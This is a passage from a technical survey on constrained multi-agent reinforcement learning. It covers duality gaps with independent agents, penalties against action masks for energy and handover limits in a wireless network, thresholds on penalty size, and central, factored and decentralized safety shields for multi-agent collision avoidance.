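In *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) prove that the duality gap is zero for teams whose members may have private observations, if the reward and costs are suitably bounded. They repeat the theorem in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* and use it to build a learning method with multipliers. Their agents can remember what they have seen but share no source of randomness.

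Alatur and colleagues' example fits this model. The two agents choose once, and the process then enters a state where nothing more happens. There are no useful observations to remember, all rewards and costs are bounded, and the budget can be met with room to spare. The theorem implies a gap of zero, but the gap is 0.41, so the theorem as stated cannot be right for independent agents.

The conflict probably comes from how the proof averages policies. Khan and Subramanian describe a policy by listing the probabilities each agent uses after each history, and these lists form a convex set. The midpoint between "both choose option 1" and "both choose option 2" is the policy in which each agent tosses its own coin. Minimax theorems of the kind they extend, which go back to Maurice Sion, normally also require such a midpoint to be at least as good as the worse of the two policies. In the example,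 at a multiplier of 1, both policies have a combined value of 3.5, but the midpoint has a value of only 3.

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, respond to the finding that multipliers can fail in potential games. They claim that the gap disappears under a strong form of the Slater condition, which requires that each agent be able to bring the expected cost below the budget by some fixed margin, whatever the other agents do. To check this condition, they have each agent in turn play a game against all the others combined, in which the agent tries to lower the cost and the others try to raise it.

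The condition holds in Alatur and colleagues' example, since either agent can always choose option 1, which brings the cost down to zero and leaves a margin of 1/2. The gap remains, so the condition isn't enough to close it. The example has only one step, but it extends to the endless discounted processes that Feng and colleagues study. If the agents face the same choice at every step and the budget grows in proportion, policies that depend only on the state have the same gap, multiplied by 1 / (1 − γ).

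Here the averaging fails in the opposite way. Feng and colleagues describe each joint policy by the probabilities of the histories it produces. The combined value is linear in these probabilities, as the minimax theorem requires. They also assume that the available probabilities form a convex set, but this is false for independent agents. The average of "both choose option 1" and "both choose option 2" is now a shared coin toss, which no pair of independent policies can reproduce.

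The minimax theorem needs an average of independent policies to stay independent and the value to be linear in that average. Of the two natural ways to average, averaging each agent's own probabilities loses linearity, and averaging the histories loses independence. With one controller, the occupancy measure provides both properties, so the gap is always zero.

Feng and colleagues say their proof follows one by Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) for correlated equilibria. The convexity assumption is reasonable for correlated equilibria because the agents can coordinate their random choices. But Feng and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which they define as a set of independent policies.

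The error can also affect Alatur and colleagues' learning method, which repeatedly finds an equilibrium at the current multiplier and then adjusts the multiplier. In their example, "both choose option 2" is an equilibrium at every multiplier up to 2, because an agent that switches alone would lower the combined reward to 2. A solver may keep returning this equilibrium until the multiplier passes 2. It must then return "both choose option 1", the multiplier falls, and the cycle repeats. Over many rounds the average cost approaches the budget of 1/2, but about half of the individual policies have a cost of 1. The method ends by drawing one of these policies at random for both agents, which meets the budget only as a coordinated policy.

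Alatur and colleagues avoid using multipliers for the team as a whole. Their agents start from a permitted joint policy and take turns improving their own policies while the others keep theirs fixed. The improving agent therefore faces an ordinary CMDP with a duality gap of zero. With only one budget, a starting policy is easy to find. The agents minimise only the cost, as a single controller would, and this problem has a deterministic solution that they can carry out independently.

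If the agents know how the process works, each update stays within the budget. The method ends near a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. In the example, "both choose option 1" is an equilibrium because an agent that changes its choice alone loses reward. Agents that start there keep earning 3, although independent agents could earn 3.09. To earn 3.5, the two agents would need to share a coin toss. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* later removed the need to take turns. According to Feng and colleagues, its method keeps every policy within the limit while the agents learn, but it also needs a permitted policy to start from.

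## Energy limits in a wireless network: penalties and action masks

A limit on expected resource use lets some runs exceed it as long as others stay far enough below it. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, study a mobile network in which every run has to stay within its limits on energy and on switches between base stations. They train the agents with penalties, then deploy them with an action mask that, before each choice, sets the probability of any action that would exceed a limit to zero. The same agents can run with or without the mask, so the study separates the effect of the penalties from that of the mask.

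### The network and its limits

In the standard setting, three base stations serve 20 moving users for 10,000 time slots. In each slot, every user requests one station, and every station either serves one of the users that requested it or switches off. A station uses the same amount of energy in every slot it is on, and it has enough energy to be on for 6,000 slots. A user makes a handover when it gets service from a different station than the last time, and it may make at most 149 per run.

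Each limit applies to one agent, but a handover requires two agents. A user that requests a new station uses none of its allowance if that station serves another user. The amount used therefore depends on the joint action, as in the bridge example.

The agents form a team whose score rewards steady service for everyone. Jeong and colleagues divide the run into ten windows of 1,000 slots and compute each user's average data rate in each window. They add 0.001 gigabits per second to each rate, because zero has no logarithm, then take the logarithms and sum them over all users. A user without service in a window adds −6.9 to the score, so a window without service for anyone scores −138. The scores below are averages per window.

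This score depends on whole windows, so the agents learn from simpler rewards in every slot. In the version with the best scores, the reward for serving a user is the user's current data rate divided by its recent average, which favours users who have had little service.

### Constant prices and rising prices

The training reward also includes a penalty for every slot in which a station is on and for every handover. Jeong and colleagues compare two ways of setting the size of these penalties. The penalty multipliers change only between training runs, according to how far the agent went over or under its limits.

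Queue-based prices start at zero in every run and change in every slot. With energy measured in slots of operation, a station's price rises by 0.4 in each slot it is on and falls by 0.6 in each slot it is off, but never below zero. A station that spreads its 6,000 slots of operation evenly over the run therefore keeps its price close to zero.

A rising penalty can grow too slowly to switch a station off before its energy runs out. Suppose a station gains a fixed amount G from each slot of operation, and a greedy controller keeps it on as long as G exceeds the penalty. The penalty rises by 0.4 per slot, so it reaches G after G/0.4 slots. The energy runs out after 6,000 slots, when the penalty has reached 2,400, so if G is above 2,400, the controller keeps the station on until the energy is gone. Multiplying the penalty by α divides the time it takes to reach G by α.

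In the experiments, a greedy controller with queue-based penalties left the network with no active station in 38% of slots. A learned policy can do better because it takes the current penalty as input and can slow down before it gets high.

### A mask that counts

Neither kind of price guarantees that a run stays within its limits. The mask does this by keeping track of what remains of each allowance and applying two rules:

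- A station without enough energy for another slot must stay off.
- A user with no handovers left may request only the station that last served it. (A user that has had no service yet may request any station, because a first connection is not a handover.)

Jeong and colleagues prove by a short induction (Proposition 1) that under these rules every run stays within all its limits, whatever the agents have learned and however the users and the radio signals behave.

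Let E_t be a station's remaining energy before slot t, and let e be the energy it needs for one slot. E_0 is positive. Suppose E_t ≥ 0. If E_t ≥ e, the station uses either e or nothing, so E_{t+1} ≥ 0. If E_t < e, the mask keeps the station off, so E_{t+1} = E_t ≥ 0. By induction, the remaining energy is never negative, so the station never uses more than its budget.

The same argument applies to handovers. A user makes at most one handover per slot, so a user with at least one handover left cannot go below zero. A user with no handovers left can get service only from its last station, and service from that station is not a handover.

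The proof makes no assumption about the policy, so it also covers untrained agents. But it requires an exact count of the energy used and, before each action, a known maximum for the energy that action can use. If a station's energy use varied with its signal strength, for example, the mask would have to reserve enough for the highest possible use.

The proof also requires that every agent always have an action within the energy limits. This condition holds here because a station can always switch off and a user can always request its last station.

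The mask gives each agent its own list of permitted actions, so it restricts the agents to a product subset of the joint actions, as traffic laws do. A user with no handovers left may not request a new station, even in a slot when that station would have served somebody else instead. In the bridge example, such a restriction ruled out useful crossings, but here it rules out almost nothing useful, because a request that a station turns down brings the user no data.

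### When the allowance runs out

The mask can keep a network within its energy limits and still leave it unable to serve users. Jeong and colleagues show this with a rule that connects users to the station with the strongest signal and keeps every station active. After 6,000 slots the network has used all its energy, and the mask shuts it down for the remaining 40% of the run.

This rule delivers an average of 6.90 gigabits per second over the full run, slightly more than the 6.83 of the agents trained with queue-based prices. But its average score is −70.9, against −23.0 for the trained agents. On their own, the four windows without service lower the rule's average score by about 55 points.

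The next table gives the share of slots in which no station is on. The mask is active in every run, so all runs stay within their limits.

| Setting | Queue-based prices | Queue-based prices times 8 | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Energy for 50% of slots instead of 60% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 2,000 slots instead of 10,000 | 16.4% | 8.3% | 5.4% |

With ordinary queue-based penalties, the stations use too much energy early in the run and then cut back. If energy is scarcer or the run is shorter, the penalty has less time to rise before the energy runs out, and the outages roughly double. Multiplying the penalty by 8 removes about half of the outages, as the greedy example suggests. Agents trained with multipliers face the full penalty from the first slot and keep their stations on at a nearly constant rate of 53% or 54%, which leaves some energy unused.

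Agents with multipliers take longer to train. Jeong and colleagues trained them for 70 runs, or 100 in the short setting, compared with 10 for agents with queue-based prices. In the standard setting, agents with the eightfold price also scored better than those with multipliers (−21.8 against −25.8). These comparisons are not very precise because each method had only five training seeds. The difference in score is barely statistically significant, and the multipliers' lower outage rate in the short setting is not significant.

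Jeong and colleagues also bound how much energy the queue-trained stations use early in a run. Let ε be an upper limit on a station's average overspending, where overspending counts for more when the price is already high. Then the expected number of slots in which the station is on, out of the first k, is at most

0.6k + √((2ε + 1)k).

ε is not known in advance, so Jeong and colleagues estimate it from test runs as 27.7 for the ordinary penalty and 1.6 for the eightfold penalty. Halfway through the run, a station's even share is 3,000 slots, which the bound allows it to exceed on average by 531 slots under the ordinary penalty and by 145 under the eightfold penalty. For multipliers, they prove only that the average violation over K training runs shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, which does not limit how early a run uses up its energy.

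Running out of handovers is less drastic. The user stays assigned to one station, which may be far away, busy or switched off. When Jeong and colleagues cut the allowance from 149 handovers to 99, the score of the best queue-trained agents hardly changed. The score of agents that learned from another reward and relied more on handovers fell from −25.9 to −27.8.

### Why the trained agents overspend

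Without the mask, at least 96% of runs broke some limit under every training method. The network has 23 limits, and a run counts as a failure if it breaks any of them by any amount, so this rate doesn't mean the penalties failed completely. If runs broke each limit independently 13% of the time, about 96% of runs would break at least one.

Multipliers are unlikely to do much better, because they control only average use. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022) show in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that the usual penalty has this weakness in general. In one of their motivating examples, each building in a group is controlled to cut its own energy costs, but together the buildings must keep the voltage of a shared power network within bounds.

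The usual method subtracts a multiplier times C from each agent's reward, where C is a function that is positive when the agents exceed the limit and negative when they stay below it. If learning converges, the discounted average of C is at most zero. Agents that stay 1 unit below the limit in nine steps out of ten and exceed it by 9 units in the tenth can meet this condition, because their average is zero. The penalty therefore enforces the limit only in expectation.

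Tabas and colleagues suggest two replacements for C. The first equals 1 − δ when C reaches a chosen tolerance and −δ otherwise, where δ is a small number. If learning converges, C then reaches the tolerance at most a fraction δ of the time, with early steps weighted more heavily. The second penalizes the amount by which C exceeds the tolerance, which limits how bad the worst cases are on average.

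Both replacements for the usual penalty were tested with two agents, each drawn to its own landmark, but it was unsafe for both agents to be at their landmarks at once. With the first replacement, the agents reached a safe joint policy sooner than with the usual penalty. In the test of the second, the usual penalty made the agents too cautious, so they took little risk but also earned less reward. A requirement on an average can therefore be too strict as well as too loose.

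Even the improved penalties don't impose a hard norm, because limiting violations to 10% of the time still allows violations in every run.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

By counting, the mask adds the remaining budget b to the state, as Castellano and colleagues did for one controller, and so turns the limit on a whole run into a hard norm for each step. If an action costs c(s, a), the feasibility set over the larger states is

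F = {((s, b), a) : c(s, a) ≤ b}.

With several limits, the state contains one remaining budget for each, and a joint action must be affordable under all of them.

This simple form of F is enough only if the agents always have an action that uses no energy. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) mentions an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station. A mask that only checks whether the battery can cover the next kilometre would let the car drive to a place where it cannot reach any charger. The mask has to compare the charge with the energy needed to reach the nearest charger, which requires a map and some look-ahead.

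Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the remaining budget to train a single learner without a mask. The name stands for "safety augmented". Their remaining budget z starts at the full budget d and changes by the rule

z_{t+1} = (z_t − l(s_t, a_t)) / γ_l,

where l is the safety cost of the action and γ_l is the discount factor for safety costs. The division accounts for the lower weight of later costs. For example, if the budget is 10, the action costs 1 and γ_l is 0.9, then 9 units remain, which are worth 10 units at the next step. In their experiments γ_l is 1, so the rule is plain subtraction.

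The learner minimises a task cost, which has its ordinary value while z is at least zero and is infinite at every step once z is negative. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for this problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one and is the best policy that does so. This is because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite.

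A computer cannot learn from infinite values, so in practice a large number n replaces infinity, which turns the prohibition back into a penalty. Three learning algorithms with this modification stayed within the budget in all test runs on a pendulum swing-up task, but a few runs exceeded it on a harder robot navigation task.

The learner needs the remaining budget as an input, in addition to the penalty. When Sootla and colleagues left the budget out of the input in a double-pendulum task, the learner used much less of its allowance and did worse at the task, presumably because it had no information about how much was left. Including the budget also makes a policy more flexible, since learners trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could later work with a budget of 40 or 80 without retraining.

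The drawback is a larger state. In the wireless network, three energy budgets and 20 handover budgets have about 10^55 possible combinations, far too many to store in a table. A neural network can take the budgets as inputs, but it has to generalise from the few combinations that occur in training. The mask avoids this problem because each agent only has to check its own count.

### How large a penalty has to be

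Suppose that the team in the wireless network receives a single penalty P the first time a run breaks a limit, and let R be the largest possible difference between the total rewards of two runs, not counting the penalty. If a joint policy breaks a limit with probability q > 0, adding the mask doesn't change the runs that would have stayed within the limits. In the other runs, the mask lowers the total reward by at most R but avoids the penalty P. The masked policy is therefore better by at least q(P − R), so if P is greater than R, every optimal policy stays within the limits.

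The argument also holds when events are random and agents choose independently, because each agent can apply the mask to itself. It does not apply to the identical vehicles at the bridge, for which no finite penalty was enough. Neither vehicle can tell when the other is going, so it cannot remove the collisions without also changing other outcomes.

R can be large. Over ten windows, a run without any service scores −1,382, while the best trained agents average about −215, so R is more than 1,100. The study's penalties also differ from P because they apply to ordinary energy use and handovers, and do not jump when a run breaks a limit.

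A penalty may have to be larger still if agents can reach a dead end long before the violation. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study this for one controller that must never enter a set of failure states. They prove that there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every penalty above p*, however large, all optimal controllers avoid failure whenever possible and are the best controllers that do so.

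The theorem assumes that actions have deterministic results, that rewards are bounded, and that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some maximum time. It also requires the permitted risk of failure to be zero, because a fixed penalty cannot reliably meet a positive limit.

In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf can drive to a resting place at one end or fall off the other. It loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the resting place, but a badly designed reward gives it 1 per unit of time while it falls. When it hits the ground, it breaks and receives the penalty. Rewards lose about 63% of their weight with each unit of time. If the robot takes five units of time to cross the shelf and one to fall, the penalty must exceed 4.4 to keep it from driving off. If the fall takes five units of time, the penalty must exceed 295, because the later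 crash is discounted much more heavily. Massiani and colleagues conclude that designers should penalise the earliest sign of unavoidable failure if they can identify it.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler bound for a similar problem. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and after a violation the agent receives −C at every later step. H is a number of steps within which a violation is certain to occur once the agent can no longer avoid it. An optimal policy never takes an unsafe action if

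C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

To see why, compare the best result of an unsafe action with the worst result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps and then pay C forever, which is worth

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and collect at least r_min at every step, for a discounted return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The bound follows from requiring the first amount to be smaller than this return and solving for C.

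The next table applies the bound to rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The last column converts the endless penalty into an equivalent one-time penalty at the time of the violation. For comparison, an agent that earned the highest reward at every step forever would have a discounted total of 100.

| H | C must exceed | Equivalent single payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
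| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The threshold for C also depends on the level of the rewards. If they lay between −1 and 0 instead, C would have to exceed 1.11 for H = 10, ten times as much as before. An agent that loses up to 1 at every step has less reason to stay in operation, so failure has to be worse to deter it.

Both of these theorems assume that actions have certain results. If chance plays a part, an agent may take an action that usually goes well and only rarely leads to a violation. Jiang and colleagues cover this case for a single learner that sees its accumulated cost. If the total cost D of a run exceeds the limit c_max, the learner pays λD. Let Ψ* be the best expected reward without any limit, and let Ψ_0 be the best expected reward among policies that never exceed it. They prove that an optimal policy exceeds the limit with probability at most α if

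λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ_0) / (α c_max).

An optimal policy must do at least as well after penalties as a policy that never incurs any, so its expected penalty is at most Ψ* − Ψ_0. Every run that exceeds the limit incurs a penalty of more than λc_max, so the probability of such a run is at most (Ψ* − Ψ_0)/(λc_max). For instance, if breaking the limit could bring at most 10 units of extra reward and c_max is 5, λ = 200 keeps the violation probability to at most 1%, and λ = 2,000 keeps it to at most 0.1%.

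As with other hard norms, some finite λ is large enough to prevent all violations in a finite model with a fixed number of steps. But λ may have to be very large if violations are very unlikely. If a violation requires six unlucky events that each have a probability of 1%, its probability is one in a trillion, and the bound gives a λ of more than two trillion. This difficulty doesn't arise in the wireless network because an agent can always prevent a violation at the last moment.

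### Agents that are still learning

These thresholds apply to optimal policies, which an agent in training does not have yet. It usually has to break a limit and receive the penalty before it can learn to stay within that limit. Many learning methods also use neural networks that give every action a positive probability, and even a small probability of breaking a limit in each slot can make violations likely over thousands of slots.

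Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the controller, because a change that improves the controller's behaviour in one state may worsen it in another. The example of the identical vehicles shows that a finite penalty may not be enough when the available policies are limited. All users in the wireless network also share one neural network, but they can behave differently because their observations differ.

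A larger penalty can also slow learning. Thomas and colleagues trained simulated robots to move forward without falling over or hitting their heads. Their method learns a model of the robot's motion and uses it to predict ten steps ahead, so it can identify some violations without the robot experiencing them. It reached similar or better rewards than several methods that do not learn such a model, with far fewer violations. When they raised the penalty C, violations became rarer but the robots took longer to learn the task.

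Sootla and colleagues found that a larger penalty is not always safer. On the double pendulum, raising their penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over the budget. At 10,000 and 100,000, the number of outliers rose again, which they attribute to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs in this task lie between 0 and 1.

A mask does not have these problems, because the forbidden actions have probability zero from the first step of training. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) is an early comparison of masks and penalties in a small strategy game, where many orders are impossible at any given moment. A learner with a mask continued to do well as the number of invalid actions grew, while one penalized for each invalid action struggled. But the experiment had only one learner, and the invalid actions were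 useless to it. In a network, an extra handover can give a user a better connection, so agents have a reason to break the limit.

Jeong and colleagues' test with several agents gives a clearer contrast, because the same trained policies broke a limit in at least 96% of runs without the mask and can never break one with it. The test compares only trained agents, since Jeong and colleagues switch the mask off during training so that the agents can learn from violations. During training, a station that has used up its allowance therefore keeps operating and receives a penalty instead of shutting down.

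If the mask stayed on during training, no run could exceed a limit, so the multipliers, which start at zero and rise only after a run exceeds one, would stay at zero. The agents' only incentive to save energy would be the loss of service at the end of the run. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a loss 1,000 slots away counts for only 0.004% of its size, so they would have almost no reason to save. Queue-based penalties would still work under the mask, because they rise as soon as a station uses more than its even share, long before its energy runs out.

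## Shields for several agents

The mask in the wireless network only requires counting, because a station can always switch off before it exceeds its limit. A moving vehicle can't stop at once, so a filter that checks only the next step can let it reach a state with no safe way to continue. A shield uses a model to determine in advance which actions avoid such states.

### How to compute a shield

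The computation is equivalent to the backward search for dead ends, but it tracks the remaining states instead of the dead ends. It starts with all the states that break no rule. Each round removes every state in which no permitted joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and the computation stops when a round removes nothing. The remaining states form the safe region W, and in each state s of W the shield permits exactly the joint actions in F*(s).

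Suppose a vehicle drives towards a barrier at speed 0, 1 or 2 and must not hit it. At each step it moves as many cells as its speed and then accelerates by 1, keeps its speed or brakes by 1. At speed 2 it needs three cells to stop, because it moves two cells before braking to speed 1 and one more before braking to 0. The table shows the round in which the computation removes each state.

| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells | 4 free cells |
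|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | safe | safe |

Round 1 removes the three states in which the vehicle is about to move further than the free cells allow. Round 2 removes the state with two free cells and speed 2, because whatever the vehicle does, it will still be moving when it reaches the barrier. Round 3 removes nothing.

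If a vehicle with three free cells and speed 1 accelerates, it will have two free cells and speed 2. It will not hit the barrier in this step or the next, but it cannot avoid hitting it in the step after that. The shield forbids the acceleration, whereas a filter against immediate collisions would permit it and later have no safe action left to permit.

With two vehicles, the same computation produces norms on joint actions. Suppose they stand facing each other with one free cell between them. Either can accelerate alone, move into the free cell and stop. If both accelerate, they will collide in the next step. The shield therefore permits three of the four combinations of "accelerate" and "stay". The norm at the one-lane bridge also permits three of four, but here the shield has to act one step before the collision.

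### What the guarantee covers

If a run starts in W and every joint action passes through the shield, the run never leaves W and never breaks the rule, whatever policy the agents follow, even an untrained one. Within the model, this guarantee holds on every possible run, which is stronger than holding with probability one. It carries over to the real system only if the model includes everything that can happen there and the rule describes what the designer wants to prevent.

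Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compute shields from a version of the decision process that records only which transitions are possible, so the model doesn't need exact probabilities. They also cite the standard result that there is a single most permissive shield, which allows every action that any shield for the same rule allows. A central shield of this kind blocks only what the hard norm itself rules out.

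Separate shields for each agent have no such best version. In the bridge example, the set of permitted joint actions has two largest product subsets, and combining them would let both vehicles go at once.

### Central and factored shields

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues extend shields from one learning agent to several. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment presents a situation and the team responds with a joint action. The team wins if it never breaks the rule. If the agents propose a joint action that could lose the game, a central shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible.

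This game uses a coarse model. In the running example, two agents move along a corridor, and the model records only the distance between them. The agents still have to learn where the rewards and walls are. A coarse model can also make the shield stricter than necessary if it does not distinguish safe from unsafe situations.

The central shield needs the whole state and all the proposed actions before any agent moves, which requires fast and reliable communication at every step. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have almost ten million. The number of states grows similarly. On the grid maps in their experiments, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents.

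Their factored shields divide the map into blocks, each with its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if one shield lets it leave and the other lets it enter. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Because the neighbouring shield may block an agent that is trying to leave, a shield can't let a second agent enter that agent's cell, even when both moves together would be safe. This rules out some permitted joint actions and may delay agents at borders.

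The computation needed for a factored shield depends on how many agents it must handle at once, not on the total number. Brorholt and colleagues point out that this saves little if many agents meet in the same place. Agents in a block must still share their positions and proposed actions with that block's shield.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs on four maps where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. All versions in the table used the same learning method, which takes the other agent into account only where conflicts occur.

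| Map | Reward without shield | Reward with central shield | Reward with factored shields | Collisions without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 0.2 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 0.3 |

Neither design allowed any collisions. The factored shields covered blocks of 3 × 3 cells. On every map, agents needed slightly more steps with them than with the central shield. In a second environment, four agents, too many for a central shield, had to cross an open area. Without shields they collided about 207 times during 20,000 training episodes in one layout and 14,419 times in another. With factored shields they never collided, but in the second layout they earned less reward than the unshielded agents.

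The same study also tested whether raising the penalty for collisions would prevent them. With independent learners, no penalty it tested guaranteed an evaluation without collisions. On two maps, agents with a high penalty stopped trying to reach their targets. The earlier results on sufficiently large penalties assume optimal policies, which these learners did not find.

A later design lets shields merge when agents come close and split when they separate. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* claims formal safety guarantees for this approach. Brorholt and colleagues object that the dynamic shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead and so cannot guarantee safety forever. For example, when the vehicle near the barrier has three free cells and speed 1, a shield that looks two steps ahead would permit the fatal acceleration,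 while one that looks three steps ahead would forbid it. A faster vehicle would need a longer look-ahead.

### Separate shields without communication

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for agents to communicate while they act. They start with a central shield and split it into one shield for each agent. The individual shields must satisfy two conditions:

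- Every combination of actions that the agents can choose from their own lists must be safe, so the lists must form a product subset of F*(s).
- Each agent must be able to work out the next state of its own shield without knowing what the others did.

The second condition can fail even when the first holds. Suppose several agents each control a water valve, and water flows through an open valve only some of the time. An agent that sees no flow through another valve can't tell whether that valve is closed. If the central shield treats a closed valve differently from an open one with no flow, the agent can no longer tell which state the shield is in.

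For each situation, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action, so each agent's list has one action. It then tries adding actions to the lists one at a time. It keeps a new action only if every combination of it with actions on the other agents' lists is safe and all the agents can still identify the next shield state.

At the bridge, the algorithm might start by allowing each vehicle only to wait. It can add "go" for vehicle 1, because vehicle 2 can only wait. It must then reject "go" for vehicle 2, because this would allow both to go. This gives vehicle 1 the right of way but rules out one of the three permitted joint actions. If the algorithm considered vehicle 2 first, vehicle 2 would have the right of way instead, so the order determines who can cross, regardless of which crossing is worth more.

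In collision tests with two agents, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 out of 25 joint actions per shield state, and the separate shields permitted 22.07. In a second environment, where the agents had momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. The differences are small, but they are averaged over all shield states, including many in which the agents are far apart. The separate shields are more restrictive when the agents are close together, which is when coordination matters most.

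Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions, and the agents earned similar rewards in most settings. In the tests without momentum, returns differed most on the Pentagon map. With random starting positions, the average return there was 88.4 with the central shield and 80.3 with separate shields; with fixed positions, it was 89.0 and 82.0. On the SUNY map with fixed positions, separate shields did better, averaging 86.6 against 83.3. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither design is consistently better on these maps. The gap was wider in the tests with momentum when the agents saw only their relative positions. In those tests, separate shields averaged 82.8 against the central shield's 70.9 with fixed starting positions, and 80.5 against 70.8 with random ones.

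Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Splitting time grows in proportion to the size of the central shield, but that size usually grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even with two agents, the central shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed redundant ones, and the version with momentum had 170,348. Removing communication during operation therefore does little to reduce the computation needed beforehand.

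Every agent must also know the same relevant facts, which in these tests are the relative positions of both agents. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) addresses agents that observe different things.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies the same problem with a shield that uses past observations. The designer writes a short program that specifies which states the team may enter next. Each agent's shield keeps a list of all the situations consistent with what the agent has observed, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

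Memory can help even blind agents. In one example, two such agents have to reach their targets on a small grid. The program fixes a sequence of three safe joint moves, and each agent follows its own part by counting steps. Before they start, the agents agree on when each will move, as with the laws fixed in advance for mobile robots.

In more general tests, an agent may have no action that is safe in every situation on its list. Yang and Yoshida call this a shield failure. They measured it for agents that chose at random among the actions their shields allowed. The table shows the results for their least restrictive shield on 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles.

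| Agents | Range of vision | Collisions | Shield failures | All agents reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no vision | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

A collision rate of zero therefore does not show that the agents can always continue safely. They can still fail by reaching a dead end caused by missing information. The method does not search for these dead ends and remove them in advance, but Yang and Yoshida use the program PRISM to compute the lowest and highest probability of failure across all policies, so the designer can discover the problem before using the shield.

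A stricter shield had no failures in these tests, but it often forced agents to stay in place. With it, all three agents reached their targets in less than 1% of runs, even when they could see two cells.

### Guarantees that rest on other agents

Brorholt and colleagues give each agent a local rule and compute its shield from what that agent can observe, rather than computing a central shield. However, an agent often can't follow its own rule if the others may take any action.

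The main example is a platoon of cars that must keep more than 0 and less than 200 metres apart. Each car sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. If two cars touch, both are damaged and stop. A car in the middle cannot guarantee a safe distance to the car ahead, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to drive.

The solution is to compute the shields in order, from the back of the platoon to the front. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumptions. The shield for the next car can rely on the last car not hitting it, because the last car's shield guarantees this. Each shield after that also relies only on guarantees from the cars behind. This order prevents circular arguments in which every agent relies on a guarantee that nobody has shown to be possible.

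With separate shields, the cars don't need to communicate on the road, but each car's shield has to allow for anything the car ahead might do. When two cars are close together, it may be safe for both to accelerate, but if the front car brakes while the rear car accelerates, they would crash. A central shield can permit the first combination and forbid the second. The rear car's separate shield must keep it from accelerating in either case.

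Separate shields take much less time to compute than a central one. With three cars, two of them controlled, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute, even after Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres. The separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of distances, the researchers stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete, while a local shield took 6.5 seconds. They used copies of this shield for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten, so adding more identical cars requires no further computation.

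Brorholt and colleagues also applied the method to a chemical plant with ten production units, where tanks must not overflow and two of them must not run empty. One of these two tanks has to supply a consumer that can use more than the tank's outside supplier delivers. Its shield relies on the other units not running empty, so this becomes an additional rule for them. The designer has to find such rules by hand, and Brorholt and colleagues leave automatic methods to future work. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

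For comparison, they trained agents without shields using MAPPO, a standard method, and penalised every step in an unsafe state. They started with a penalty of 100 and doubled it until safety began to worsen, which gave a penalty of 1,600 for the platoon. Many runs still violated the rule. The best unshielded policy had a cost of 16,854, lower than the 26,435 of the best shielded policy, because its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. In the chemical plant, the shielded agents had the lowest cost, 172 compared with 291 without shields. The shielded and unshielded agents used different learning methods, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the shields.

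### Choosing among contracts

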